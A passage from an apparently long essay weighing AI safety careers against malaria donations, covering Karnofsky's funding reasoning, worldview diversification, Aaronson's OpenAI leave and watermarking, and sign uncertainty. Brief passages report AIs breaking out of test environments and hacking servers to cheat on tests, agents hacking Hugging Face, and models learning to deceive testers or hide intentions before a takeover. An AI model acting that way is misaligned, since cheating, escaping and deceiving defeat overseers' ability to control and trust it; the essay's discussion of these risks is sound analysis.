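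But understanding an argument doesn't require believing its conclusion. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who develops his own theories in his research but says that if he were made dictator, he should follow the consensus of economists. Similarly, a safety researcher could pursue an idea she thinks is probably wrong, because the field needs somebody to test it. So Hyvärinen's low credence was less of an obstacle to research than her inability to see why other people were convinced.

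One commenter who works on AI safety advised her to do something else, since there are plenty of other important problems and she didn't need to settle this one. Another reader disagreed, saying that if she kept investigating she might find an assumption that believers had never stated, or a flaw in their case. The first suggestion seems better for someone who wants a job soon, and the second for someone with the time and patience to investigate.

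Deferring to experts can raise the expected value the woman assigns to her work, but her lack of understanding can easily cancel out that gain. If she raises her credence from 3 to 5 per cent, the expected value of a given piece of work rises by two thirds. But if she is less than 60 per cent as effective as she had assumed because she doesn't understand the problem, the work is worth less than she thought before she deferred. Her lack of understanding matters less if she does accounting for a safety organisation than if she chooses its research projects.

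She can also rely on others for only part of the argument. One suggestion from these discussions is to write out the case for safety work step by step and mark each step she accepts only because someone she trusts believes it. She can then look for evidence on those steps, and she will know which beliefs to reconsider if that person changes his mind. Lewis adds that it may be better to wait a while before making a large, irreversible decision such as a career change, even after one's credence supports it.

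## GiveWell and Open Philanthropy: from doubt to a divided budget

Holden Karnofsky first heard the case for working on AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, but wasn't persuaded. In 2016 he made it a major priority at Open Philanthropy, a large funder that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. He published his reasons along the way, including some that he later abandoned. Unlike Hyvärinen, he had a research staff and could talk to leading AI researchers. But he was still only partly convinced in 2016, and Open Philanthropy divided its money among several causes.

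### Marking down a rough estimate

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky argued that ranking options by estimated value alone leaves out what you knew before you saw the estimates. In his example, you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If you ranked your options by estimated value alone, you should let the child drown. Similarly, a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5, because few restaurants are that good and three reviews are little evidence.

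What you believed before seeing the estimate is your *prior*. Karnofsky assumed that the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. The variance of each is the square of its standard deviation, which measures how widely it spreads. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives

**adjusted mean = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)**

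Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, did the mathematics. Take a prior with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000. The adjusted mean is

**(1 + 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ 1.001**

So this estimate barely raises the mean. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 would raise it more, to about 1.09. If the error grows in proportion to the claim, larger claims eventually move the mean less. This was Karnofsky's answer to Pascal's mugging. He thought it much better than assigning a 99.99 per cent chance that the mugger's argument is wrong, because a large enough promise is still large when divided by 10,000.

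The result depends on the shape of the prior. A normal prior with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 gives any action less than a 1 in a billion billion chance of being worth more than 10. Someone who starts with this prior has almost ruled out exceptional opportunities before looking at any evidence. In a comment, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust rough estimates but denied that a normal or log-normal prior fits cases like Pascal's mugging.

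A log-normal prior, which is a bell curve in powers of ten, allows for much larger differences between options. Suppose the prior centres on 1, the estimate is 1,000, and each could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The middle of the adjusted range is then about 32. David Barry, another commenter, showed that the width of such a prior matters too. He started with an estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100, and assumed this was about as good as the best 5 per cent of charities doing that work. A typical one then saves a life for $4,500 if nearly all of those charities fall within a factor of 10,000 of one another, or for $260 if they fall within a factor of ten.

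Coverage Critic's *the optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) criticises Bayesian remedies like Karnofsky's for replacing a messy problem with a neat one that may be no easier to solve. Karnofsky partly agreed, saying that he trusted his intuitions more than the formula and that people usually can't write down a reasonable prior for charities.

The woman with 3 per cent credence can still apply the correction to her hopeful estimate that safety work would do about 13 times as much good as her malaria donations. Suppose that, before making this estimate, she expected such a career to do a tenth as much good as the donations. If her prior is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and her estimate has a standard error of 13, the estimate falls from 13 to about 0.18, so she should donate. If her prior is log-normal, and the prior and the estimate are each uncertain by a factor of ten,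 the median of her adjusted estimate is about 1.1. The mean is about four, because she still allows a small chance that the work is hundreds of times better than donating. Karnofsky's argument gives her good reason to lower her estimate, but how far depends on whether she thinks some careers do hundreds of times as much good as others.

### The Singularity Institute

In 2010 Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that people were wrong to laugh off the subject. But he did not think a donor could do much good through the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the problem and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). GiveWell's supporters kept asking about the institute, and in 2012 he explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend it, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

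One of Karnofsky's objections was to the institute's plan to work out how to give a superintelligent AI goals in harmony with human ones. He thought that even if a hundred of the world's best experts had checked such a design, switching it on would end in disaster more than 90 per cent of the time, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He preferred AI that works as a tool, like Google Maps, which compares routes and shows you the best one but doesn't drive you there. He thought advanced AI would probably work like this by default, and that the institute might be increasing the danger by concentrating on *agents*, systems that carry out the actions they choose.

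He also saw little sign that the institute's staff could achieve their goals. Some donors replied that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify their support, but both he and the institute's leading figures rejected that argument. He thought the institute would probably serve its mission better with less money. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or lacked a clear written answer from the institute. Muehlhauser later went to work for Open Philanthropy.

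Karnofsky's prediction about tools has not held up well. By 2026 companies were building agents in large numbers, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. His doubts about the institute were a separate matter, and in the same essay he called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area. Someone today might likewise take AI risk seriously and still turn down a job because she doubts the employer's plan.

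### Waiting for the experts to object

In 2012, Karnofsky was doubtful mainly because hardly anyone with relevant expertise agreed with the institute. He assumed the experts had strong counterarguments but hadn't bothered to publish them. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) says he came to think there were no such experts, because no academic field studied the question.

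Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes at greater length how this happened. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly ignored AI risk, or avoided it for fear of looking unserious, but had no definite reasons to dismiss it. Then *Superintelligence* came out. He had skimmed it beforehand, thought it made much the same case as the institute, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it won a good deal of praise, the criticisms seemed weak to him, and nobody used his distinction between tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 strengthened his impression that he wasn't missing any strong counterarguments. Progress in machine learning also made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that it might be hard to inspect how they work.

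Hyvärinen became less worried when she read the same book because she was judging its arguments, whereas Karnofsky already knew them and was judging how experts responded. Their response was good evidence against his earlier theory, since researchers with a decisive objection would probably have raised it once the book was famous. It is weaker evidence that the danger is large, because researchers who haven't thought about a question can't offer much support for either answer.

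### Acting on a 10 per cent chance

Open Philanthropy's decision concerned *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the probability that it would arrive within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 per cent. He gave surveys of experts little weight because most answers seemed to have been given without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, including Amodei, who were close friends of his and, as he admitted, not a representative sample.

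He thought a catastrophe was less likely than transformative AI itself. He expected AI to do more good than harm, and he did not think the overall likelihood of a worldwide catastrophe from an AI accident was high. If transformative AI led to catastrophe one time in ten, for example, his 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 would imply a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe by then, the bottom of the moderate range.

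In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky judged the cause by its importance, how neglected it was, and whether anyone could make progress on it. He had long accepted that it was important and neglected, but had doubted that people could usefully prepare for a technology so far off. By 2016 he thought researchers could already work on some of the problems, such as stopping a system from tampering with its reward signal. Even if the early research proved useless, paying for it would train people who might be needed later. He also thought philanthropists were well placed to take such risks, because they can support a field for decades before it produces anything.

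Karnofsky at first committed mainly senior staff time, since few projects were ready for large grants, and planned to review the commitment after about a year. His team looked for critics and held 25 conversations with AI researchers. It met fewer strong sceptics than expected, though a few likely sceptics declined to talk. He listed ways he could be wrong: his friends might be reinforcing one another's views, AI companies might do the work anyway, and publicity might lead to bad regulation.

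He made this case without estimating how many lives a dollar would save, which fits his earlier distrust of such estimates. But in 2011 that distrust had led him to prefer charities with strong evidence, which AI safety lacked. He said he had come to rely less on being able to test and correct a project along the way, partly because he had read about philanthropists who achieved a great deal mostly by thinking carefully. He allowed for successes being better remembered than failures, but nobody can say exactly how large that allowance should be.

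### Dividing money between worldviews

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky uses "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. Worldview diversification means putting substantial resources behind each worldview that seems plausible, instead of giving everything to the one with the highest expected value.

He begins with the case against it. GiveWell's best charity then saved a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against cages improved hens' lives by the equivalent of a year of life for about one cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, and none if hens don't matter. The two causes are unlikely to be about equally good, and a 1 per cent chance that one is 10,000 times better would be enough to justify giving it everything. A foundation can take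 that gamble more easily than an investor can, because it doesn't go bankrupt if it fails to help anyone.

His first reply is that returns diminish. He guessed that in causes like AI risk, giving ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten equal sums and ten worldviews. A single sum would do 1 unit of good if given to any of the first nine worldviews and 5 units if given to the tenth. Giving all ten sums to the tenth does 2 × 5 = 10 units, while giving one sum to each does 9 + 5 = 14.

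If returns diminish at that rate at every scale, the funder can do better still by giving about 53 per cent to the best worldview and 5 per cent to each of the others, for a total of 15.7 units. A funder who only wants to maximise expected value should therefore diversify when the options are this close. If the best worldview were 100 times as good as the others, it should get nearly 99 per cent, and dividing the money equally would waste almost half the good the funder could do. Karnofsky accepts that this argument fails when one worldview is much better than the others.

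His second argument is about fairness. Before they know which of them will be rich, people with different values might all agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more money will also support the others' causes, up to the point where returns diminish. On his figures, a rich person who keeps the agreement does half as much good for her own cause as she could have, and the others gain far more by their own standards. A funder that is unsure which of these people it agrees with can act as though it had made the agreement.

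Coefficient Giving has since made disagreement about values its main argument for dividing its budget. *Worldview Diversification* says there may be no common scale on which to compare animal welfare, human health and the long-term future. The organisation divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". This argument applies less to a choice between AI and malaria than to one between hens and children. The woman with 3 per cent credence measures both causes by the deaths of people now alive, so she already has a common scale. She lacks a reliable estimate of what safety work achieves, though she may also be unsure how far to trust reasoning that nobody can test.

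Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argues that fixed budgets for each worldview imply inconsistent values and miss changes that would be better by every worldview's standards. Suppose another $1 million would help 100 million hens or save 200 people this year, and would help 50 million hens or save 400 people next year. If the funder moves $1 million from health to hens this year and moves it back next year, it helps 50 million more hens and saves 200 more people over the two years. It could capture gains like this by allowing loans between its budgets.

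### What the funder spends now

In 2024 Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation.

Coefficient Giving's funding for global health has grown at least as abruptly. In 2025 it approved over $400 million for human and farm animal welfare together, according to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient increased its funding for GiveWell's grants to $1 billion in July 2026. Before that, GiveWell reported, Coefficient had expected GiveWell's recommendations to make up only a little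 over a tenth of its 2026 giving. The AI and health figures cover different categories and periods, so they can't be compared exactly, but each cause now gets roughly $1 billion.

At its 2026 rate, Coefficient alone would spend $10 billion on AI safety in less than ten years, whereas all philanthropists together would have needed about eighty years at the 2024 rate. Other funders are growing too. The *ai safety funder bulletin* puts Longview's 2025 grants at over $60 million, more than twice the 2024 figure. If returns diminish as quickly as Karnofsky guessed, a donor's next dollar does much less good than it would have in 2016.

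### One donor and one career

Karnofsky doesn't recommend worldview diversification to someone who gives $100 a year, or even $100,000. The woman's $20,000 is one part in 50,000 of what Coefficient is spending on AI safety this year, far too little to affect the returns. If her first dollar does more good in one cause than in another, her last dollar almost certainly does too.

Splitting her donations may barely reduce the number of people she saves, though. If $10 billion removes a hundredth of the risk, $20,000 a year saves 4.8 people through AI safety or 4.4 through malaria prevention, and an even split saves 4.6. If $10 billion removes a tenth of the risk, AI safety saves 48, and an even split saves about 22 fewer people a year than giving everything to AI safety. She can reasonably split her money for the sake of fairness or her own motivation when her estimates are close, but she would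 save far fewer people by doing so when they are far apart.

Some of a large funder's reasons for dividing its budget don't apply to someone choosing a career. If a foundation backs ten independent causes, each with a 10 per cent chance of a great success, it has a 65 per cent chance of at least one. Karnofsky valued this partly because a foundation without any successes learns that it may be doing something wrong. Someone who puts her career into one such cause has a 10 per cent chance of a great success and learns much less from failure. A foundation can also keep specialists in several fields in case its views change, whereas she would have to keep up several sets of skills herself.

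She can instead think of herself as part of a portfolio that others have already started. A contributor to *the train to crazy town* argues that going "all in" on a neglected cause may be the best way for one person to diversify what society supports. A reply points out that even Coefficient's giving in 2025 was about 0.001 per cent of the world's output, so the same reasoning might apply to large funders. This reasoning would have strongly favoured AI safety in 2016 and favours it less now that the field is larger, though very few people work in it compared with most professions.

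Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, spent most of his time there on global health and wellbeing. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that he was glad his colleagues worked on AI but at first doubted that it was as important or tractable as they thought. He has since been struck that people who expected rapid progress predicted it much better than he did. Because others were already working on AI, he could keep working on global health without the organisation neglecting a risk he might be underestimating. Someone choosing a career can apply the same reasoning to the world as a whole, as long as enough people are working on the causes they don't choose.

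Whether a field is short of people or money also matters. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its own work, and that AI safety has more promising projects than people to carry them out. It is hiring, so it has an interest in saying this, but the funding figures also suggest that people are scarcer than money. If about 1,400 people work in the field, $1 billion comes to more than $700,000 for each of them, although some of it pays for computing or for later years. GiveWell says that it needs much more money than it expects to raise. So the woman could work in AI safety and give what she can spare to malaria prevention, as long as she is good enough at the work to add something that the money can't already buy.

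Working in both fields at once is a worse compromise, because people often need years to become useful in either. She can more easily work in one and then the other, and she can begin with a limited trial, much as Open Philanthropy began with staff time and a date for review.

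## Scott Aaronson's leave: a sceptic takes a safety job for a year

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has spent most of his career studying what quantum computers can and can't do. In a June blog post, *OpenAI!* (2022), he announced that he would take a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, which released ChatGPT later that year. He would work mostly from home and keep 30 per cent of his time for his quantum research centre and students. He didn't yet know which problems he would work on.

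Aaronson did not think a catastrophe was likely. He had known since about 2005 that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others wanted people to drop everything and work on AI risk, but he kept his distance from the subject. Nine months into his leave, he put the chance that AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 per cent, lower than the woman's 3 per cent. His reasons for taking the job had little to do with the size of the risk.

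### Important but out of reach

Before 2022, Aaronson's main objection was that even if AI was a huge danger, people knew too little about future systems to do anything useful, and might do harm by trying. This objection concerns *tractability*, meaning how much progress extra work on a problem would make. Suppose someone's credence in catastrophe stays at 2 per cent, but the chance that her career would avert an otherwise certain catastrophe rises from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million. The expected number of living people she saves then rises from 1.6 to 160.

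In an interview published in April 2023, Aaronson told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that scientists need either a clear mathematical theory or data, because they need something outside their own heads to check their ideas against. Quantum computing had a theory long before it had interesting machines, and machine learning had little theory but plenty of data. AI safety had neither for decades, and it reminded Aaronson of theology, since people were reasoning from first principles about a being far more powerful than themselves. Then OpenAI built GPT-3, which writes text, and DALL-E 2, which makes pictures, and researchers could test their ideas on real systems. Aaronson's former student Paul Christiano had also begun to develop a mathematical theory.

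By 2022 Yudkowsky, by contrast, had come to think that humanity was almost certainly doomed, and he saw basically no promising research. Filan pointed out that Yudkowsky still wanted people to try. This is consistent with his pessimism, because raising humanity's chance of survival from 0.001 to 0.002 per cent adds as much expected value as raising it from 98 to 98.001 per cent. Aaronson thought many people would give up at the lower odds.

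Filan also asked whether the most frightening problems would appear only in systems unlike today's, such as AI clever enough to deceive its testers. Aaronson answered that if AI jumped straight from harmless to secretly plotting, humanity was probably doomed whatever anyone did. He found it more plausible that AI would learn to deceive gradually and do it badly at first, which would let researchers study its failures. For example, when someone asked GPT for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, it wrote code with a condition called "not five" that checked for five.

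He also called the gradual scenario more productive to work on. That is a good reason to choose research that would help in that scenario, but it isn't evidence that the scenario will happen. If the woman thinks half of her 3 per cent comes from sudden jumps that her work can't affect, she should count only the other 1.5 per cent. Her work then has to be twice as effective to match her malaria donations.

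### Two figures of 2 per cent

In early 2023 Aaronson wrote that his "Faust parameter" might be as high as 0.02, meaning that he might accept up to a 2 per cent chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers mistook this for a forecast, but someone willing to accept a 2 per cent risk could believe that the real risk is 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent.

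His actual forecast, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), happened to be about the same. He saw a roughly 2 per cent chance that the race to build generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, would play a central causal role in human extinction. He thought an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century was much more likely, and he expected AI to be involved in some way if one happened, simply because AI would be part of everything. The 2 per cent therefore excludes disasters to which AI contributes without being a central cause.

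One reason he didn't put the chance of catastrophe higher was that education tends to improve people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He doubted that an AI could master moral philosophy yet never question an order to fill the world with paperclips, though he admitted it was possible. He also gave the AI race a similar or higher chance of playing a central role in saving humanity, and favoured continuing AI research with extreme caution. Someone who shares these beliefs has little reason to want the research stopped, but may still want better safety methods, which could lower the chance of catastrophe without lowering the chance that AI helps save humanity.

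### A question that suited him

Readers of Aaronson's blog had asked what it would take for him to work on AI safety. He replied that he would need a technical question that he had an unusual angle on and might be able to answer. He said he had a terrible record when he worked on things only because he felt he should. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask Aaronson whether he was serious.

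*Personal fit* is how well a person would do in a particular job. It matters as much as credence does, because boredom that halves how much someone gets done reduces the expected value of her work as much as halving her credence would. Aaronson's field, computational complexity theory, studies how hard it is to solve problems and to check solutions. Christiano had already used ideas from it to ask how people could check the work of an AI more capable than themselves, and the safety researchers Aaronson met were even keener on this approach than he was.

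Aaronson fitted the job despite knowing little about the subject, because he could see problems that he knew how to attack. He had studied AI for only a year or two as a graduate student, and five months into his leave he said he felt sheepish about giving a lecture on AI safety (Aaronson, 2022). Hyvärinen knew machine learning better than he did, but she couldn't see why safety researchers were worried.

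Fit also depends on what else a person could do. In an exchange under *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* (2025), a reader asked why proofs would help more than engineering. Aaronson replied that theorists had laid the foundations of modern cryptography, so it was worth finding out whether they could do something similar for AI. He added that he had never been much of a software engineer, so his main alternatives within AI safety were moral philosophy and political advocacy. This explains why he chose theory over other safety work, but someone in the woman's position also has to ask whether the safety job she is best at would do more good than her present profession and her donations.

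### What came of the leave

The one-year leave became two, and Aaronson joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which has since closed. His best-known result there was a way to *watermark* text, or mark it invisibly as AI-written. A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word and drawing one at random. Aaronson's method replaces the random draws with numbers that look random but depend on a secret key. The probabilities stay the same, so the writing gets no worse, but someone with the key can detect the pattern with more than 99.9 per cent confidence.

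OpenAI never used the watermarking method, partly because it feared customers would leave for a rival. Google DeepMind uses a very similar one in its Gemini models, but people have to apply for access to the detector, and Aaronson complains that few get it. A student can also remove the watermark by asking for an essay in French and putting it through a translation program.

In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave him a grant to build a group in Texas that applies theory to AI safety. He assessed his progress in a talk that October, published as *Theory and AI Alignment*. He said that safety research had advanced almost entirely by trial and error, and that methods found this way might fail against a superintelligence. After more than three years, he still had no "systematic answer" to what theorists could do about this, only a collection of problems on which theory had helped or might help.

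One of those problems came from Christiano. If a neural network behaves in a way that would be an extraordinary coincidence if its settings were random, is there always an explanation that someone could check quickly? Aaronson and his student John Dunbar didn't answer this, but they worked out which kinds of random network the question makes sense for.

Nobody can say how much any of this has lowered the risk of catastrophe. Aaronson had stated modest aims in 2022: to learn new things, do some interesting research, write papers about it and have a break from teaching. The leave showed him that he could find safety problems worth his time, and he has kept working on them. But staying in a field is weak evidence that the work matters, because people also stay for good colleagues and steady funding.

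Aaronson came to judge his earlier doubts more harshly than he judged his research. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he himself had been wrong. During his leave, he had told Filan that he would be more scared if an AI deceived people for its own purposes, copied itself over the internet and covered its tracks. By August 2026, several AIs had broken out of their test environments and hacked into servers to steal data, though only to cheat on tests that people had set them. This somewhat supports his view that people would see smaller failures before a catastrophe, but the evidence leaves out any failures that people didn't notice.

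By then AI was also solving so many open problems in mathematics that Aaronson no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. A mathematician who moves to AI safety now gives up less than Aaronson did in 2022, and he urged others to follow him. But an AI that can prove theorems about quantum computing can probably prove them about AI safety too, so a theorist's skills may also be worth less to the field than when Aaronson joined.

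### Waiting until the subject was respectable

Some critics complained on social media in 2022 that Aaronson had waited to get involved until AI safety was respectable. He agreed that he had, but said he could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades despite opposition from mainstream scientists. He concluded that the best time to enter a fringe subject is when you can see how it will become mainstream, as he had done with quantum computing in the 1990s. He also said that if he had been readier to accept strange worries, he would have accepted many bad ones too, and they might have paralysed him. He admitted that this reasoning could be self-serving.

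Aaronson's later account makes his delay seem more like ordinary deference. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post named after a book on AI risk, he recalls that around 2008 he went along with most of his fellow computer scientists, who found worries about AI comically premature. Deferring to them may have been a sensible policy that happened to fail in this case. But not everyone can follow that policy, because someone has to do early work like Christiano's, which helped persuade Aaronson that theorists could make progress.

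Waiting also has a drawback, since people who join a field later usually add less. If each doubling of the field removes the same share of the risk, Aaronson added only a tenth as much by joining a field of about 400 people in 2022 as he would have by joining when it had 40. But this holds only if the first 40 people had useful work to do, which he had doubted.

### Work that helps even if no catastrophe is coming

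Aaronson was interested in both superhuman systems and present misuse of AI, such as spam, surveillance and propaganda, and he thought that research on one would help with the other. He told Filan that if people can't stop a language model from giving bomb-making advice, they can hardly expect to control something far more capable. Some safety researchers told him they cared about the survival of humanity, not students who cheat on term papers. He answered that watermarking raises the general question of whether people can mark an AI so that they will always recognise its output.

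Benefits like these make a safety job easier to justify for someone who doubts that a catastrophe is coming. The woman's malaria donations would save 178 people over forty years. If her safety work did as much good in the present as saving 89 people, its effect on catastrophic risk would only have to match the other 89, and her break-even chance of making a difference would fall from 1 in 45 million to 1 in 90 million. If the present benefits were worth more than 178 lives, she would have reason to take the job even if she thought the catastrophe impossible. She would also have less reason to worry about spending her career on a danger that turned out not to be real.

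But such benefits may not appear. OpenAI never switched on its watermark, so the tool caught no cheats, and even the benefits of a perfect watermark would be hard to compare with saving 89 children. AI companies also have reasons of their own to prevent some kinds of misuse, so they might have paid someone else to do the same work. The woman could also lose more than she gains if she chooses projects because they are useful now and neglects those most likely to matter in a catastrophe.

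### Boaz Barak's optimism

Boaz Barak, another theoretical computer scientist, works at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. Around New Year 2026 he published *You will be OK*, an essay for young people frightened by AI. He writes there that perhaps his main reason for doing the work is that it is important and he is optimistic that people can largely solve the problem, though he says his optimism could be wrong. Like Aaronson, he gives tractability as a reason. He declines to debate the probability of doom.

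In an earlier comment on Aaronson's 2023 post, Barak had given two reasons for being less worried than Yudkowsky. He saw no reason to expect a superintelligent AI to pursue a goal single-mindedly. He also doubted that an AI could hide its intentions flawlessly until it was ready to take over, because modern AI does nothing flawlessly.

In the essay he advises readers to focus on the futures they can influence and not to dwell on a probability of doom they can't control. He points out that Americans and Russians went about their lives for decades under the threat of nuclear war. On 1 January he added that he meant the title as a prediction that most of his readers would be all right, and as a suggestion to live day to day as if they would be, but not as a guarantee.

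This advice is reasonable for worry but would be odd for careers, because a person who planned only for the 97 per cent of futures without a catastrophe would never try to prevent one. A reader similarly pointed out that people avoid smoking and wear seat belts even though the deaths they fear are unlikely. Barak replied that he had made an exception for dangers people have some control over. The woman therefore still has to decide how much control she has, and a chance of one in a few million gives her only a little.

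Another reader worried that AI companies select strongly for optimists. Someone else replied that this makes the deep concern of many well-informed people at those companies more striking. Barak is an optimist, but he still thinks about failure. His Harvard course, *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026), recommended that applicants for autumn 2026 read an essay called "It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?"

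### What a trial year is worth

Suppose the woman takes a year away from her profession to try AI safety work. She gives up $20,000 in donations, which would have saved about 4.4 people. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that the year reveals safety work twice as valuable as her alternative, which she then does for the remaining 39 years of her career. In each of those years she would save the equivalent of 4.4 more people than she would have by donating, so

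**expected gain = 0.1 × 39 × 4.4 ≈ 17 lives**

Her net gain is about 13 lives, even if she achieves nothing during the trial. She would break even with only a 1 in 39 chance, or about 2.6 per cent, of finding such work.

The trial does so well because she can go back. If safety work would achieve nothing in the other 90 per cent of cases, committing to it for forty years without a trial would save about 36 people in expectation, compared with 178 by donating. The *value of information* is how much learning something first improves the expected result of a decision. It is zero if nothing she could learn would change what she does, so a trial is pointless for someone who will return to her profession whatever she learns.

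A trial can also be worthless if its results are misleading. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that safety work is twice as valuable as donating, and a 90 per cent chance that it is half as valuable. The trial year goes well 80 per cent of the time if safety work is better, and 20 per cent of the time if it is worse. If she stays whenever the trial goes well, she gains 14 lives in expectation from the cases where safety work is better and loses 16 from the cases where it is worse, before counting any loss from the trial year itself. She would do better to donate even after an encouraging result, so she has no reason to run the trial.

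Someone who tries the field for a year can learn whether she enjoys the research and can keep up with her colleagues. She probably won't learn whether the field's work lowers the risk, which Aaronson had not settled after two years at a leading company. So a trial is much more useful to someone who doubts her ability than to someone who doubts that anyone can help.

She may also find it harder to go back than the calculation assumes. Aaronson had a professorship to return to and never entirely left it. If a year away permanently reduced what she could later donate by a little over 8 per cent, the expected gain of 13 lives would disappear.

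The 39 years are also a guess. By September 2026 Aaronson no longer knew what to tell his graduate students about their careers, and one of Barak's readers complained that experts disagreed too much for young people to plan. If AI took over both kinds of work within ten years, only nine years would remain after the trial. The expected gain would fall to 4 lives, slightly less than the expected loss from the trial year. The same calculation applies to someone ten years from retirement, so a trial year is generally more worthwhile early in a career.

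Shorter trials avoid some of these problems. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, takes visiting researchers for ten weeks and aims to offer full-time jobs to those who fit in well. The donations the woman would forgo in ten weeks would have saved less than one life, and the trial would be worthwhile if it had about a 1 in 200 chance of leading her to work twice as valuable as her alternative. She would also learn what people who know the work think of her ability. But the centre wants people with a strong background in mathematics, so she might have to look for a short project elsewhere.

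## A safety job at an AI company: when the work might do harm

An employee of Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, works on making the company's models more capable and believes that this lowers existential risk on balance. In an online argument about whether people at AI companies are behaving badly, the employee gave about a 25 per cent chance that this work is a horrible mistake and immensely harmful, and said that doing it at other AI companies is probably quite bad for the world.

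The woman with 3 per cent credence would do safety research, so she might put her own chance of doing harm lower than 25 per cent, but she can't put it at zero. She faces *sign uncertainty*, which means she doesn't know whether her work will lower or raise the risk she wants to reduce. To allow for it, she has to subtract:

**net chance of making a difference = chance of averting a catastrophe − chance of causing one**

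Suppose her work has a 75 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 3.3 million, the hopeful estimate, and a 25 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 times the hopeful estimate, or 1 in 6.6 million. That is still almost seven times her break-even chance of 1 in 45 million. But if the harm would be three times as large as the help, the expected benefit is zero (0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0). Many people also think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If she gives double weight to deaths she causes, the benefit disappears once the harm is 1.5 times as large as the help.

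Sign uncertainty matters more to people who doubt that a catastrophe is coming, because the world they might damage is probably safe already. Written out in full, the formula is

**baseline risk × chance of averting a catastrophe that is coming − (1 − baseline risk) × chance of causing one that isn't**

At a credence of 3 per cent, the chance of causing a new catastrophe counts 97 ÷ 3, or about 32, times as much as the chance of averting a coming one. A 1 in 3.2 million chance of causing a new catastrophe would therefore cancel out a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a coming one. But she shouldn't apply the factor of 32 mechanically. If her credence is low because she thinks AI is hard to make dangerous, she should also think it hard to cause a catastrophe by accident.

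### Bringing the danger forward by 53 minutes

Some safety methods also make AI more useful. For example, companies pay people to judge a chatbot's answers, build a model of those people's preferences, and use it to train the chatbot. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes this as a standard technique for both improving AI and making it safer. A more reliable chatbot earns more money, which pays for a more powerful one.

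A safety researcher could cancel the good she does by speeding up AI progress very slightly. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would cut the risk from 3 to 2.7 per cent, because people would have longer to prepare. At that rate, bringing it forward by 53 minutes would raise the risk by about 1 in 3.3 million, enough to cancel the whole benefit in her hopeful estimate. Someone who speeds up the world's AI progress by one part in 10,000 would bring it forward by that much in a year. Most safety researchers probably have a much smaller effect, and some slow companies down by finding faults, but she should ask which kind of work she would be doing.

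People who start or fund companies can have far larger effects. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI millions of dollars when OpenAI was new. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, an essay by someone who spent two years in the field, suggests that the grant may have raised the risk of extinction by helping to establish a company that was about to become a for-profit business. Open Philanthropy thought hard about its grants, but people still disagree about whether this one helped.

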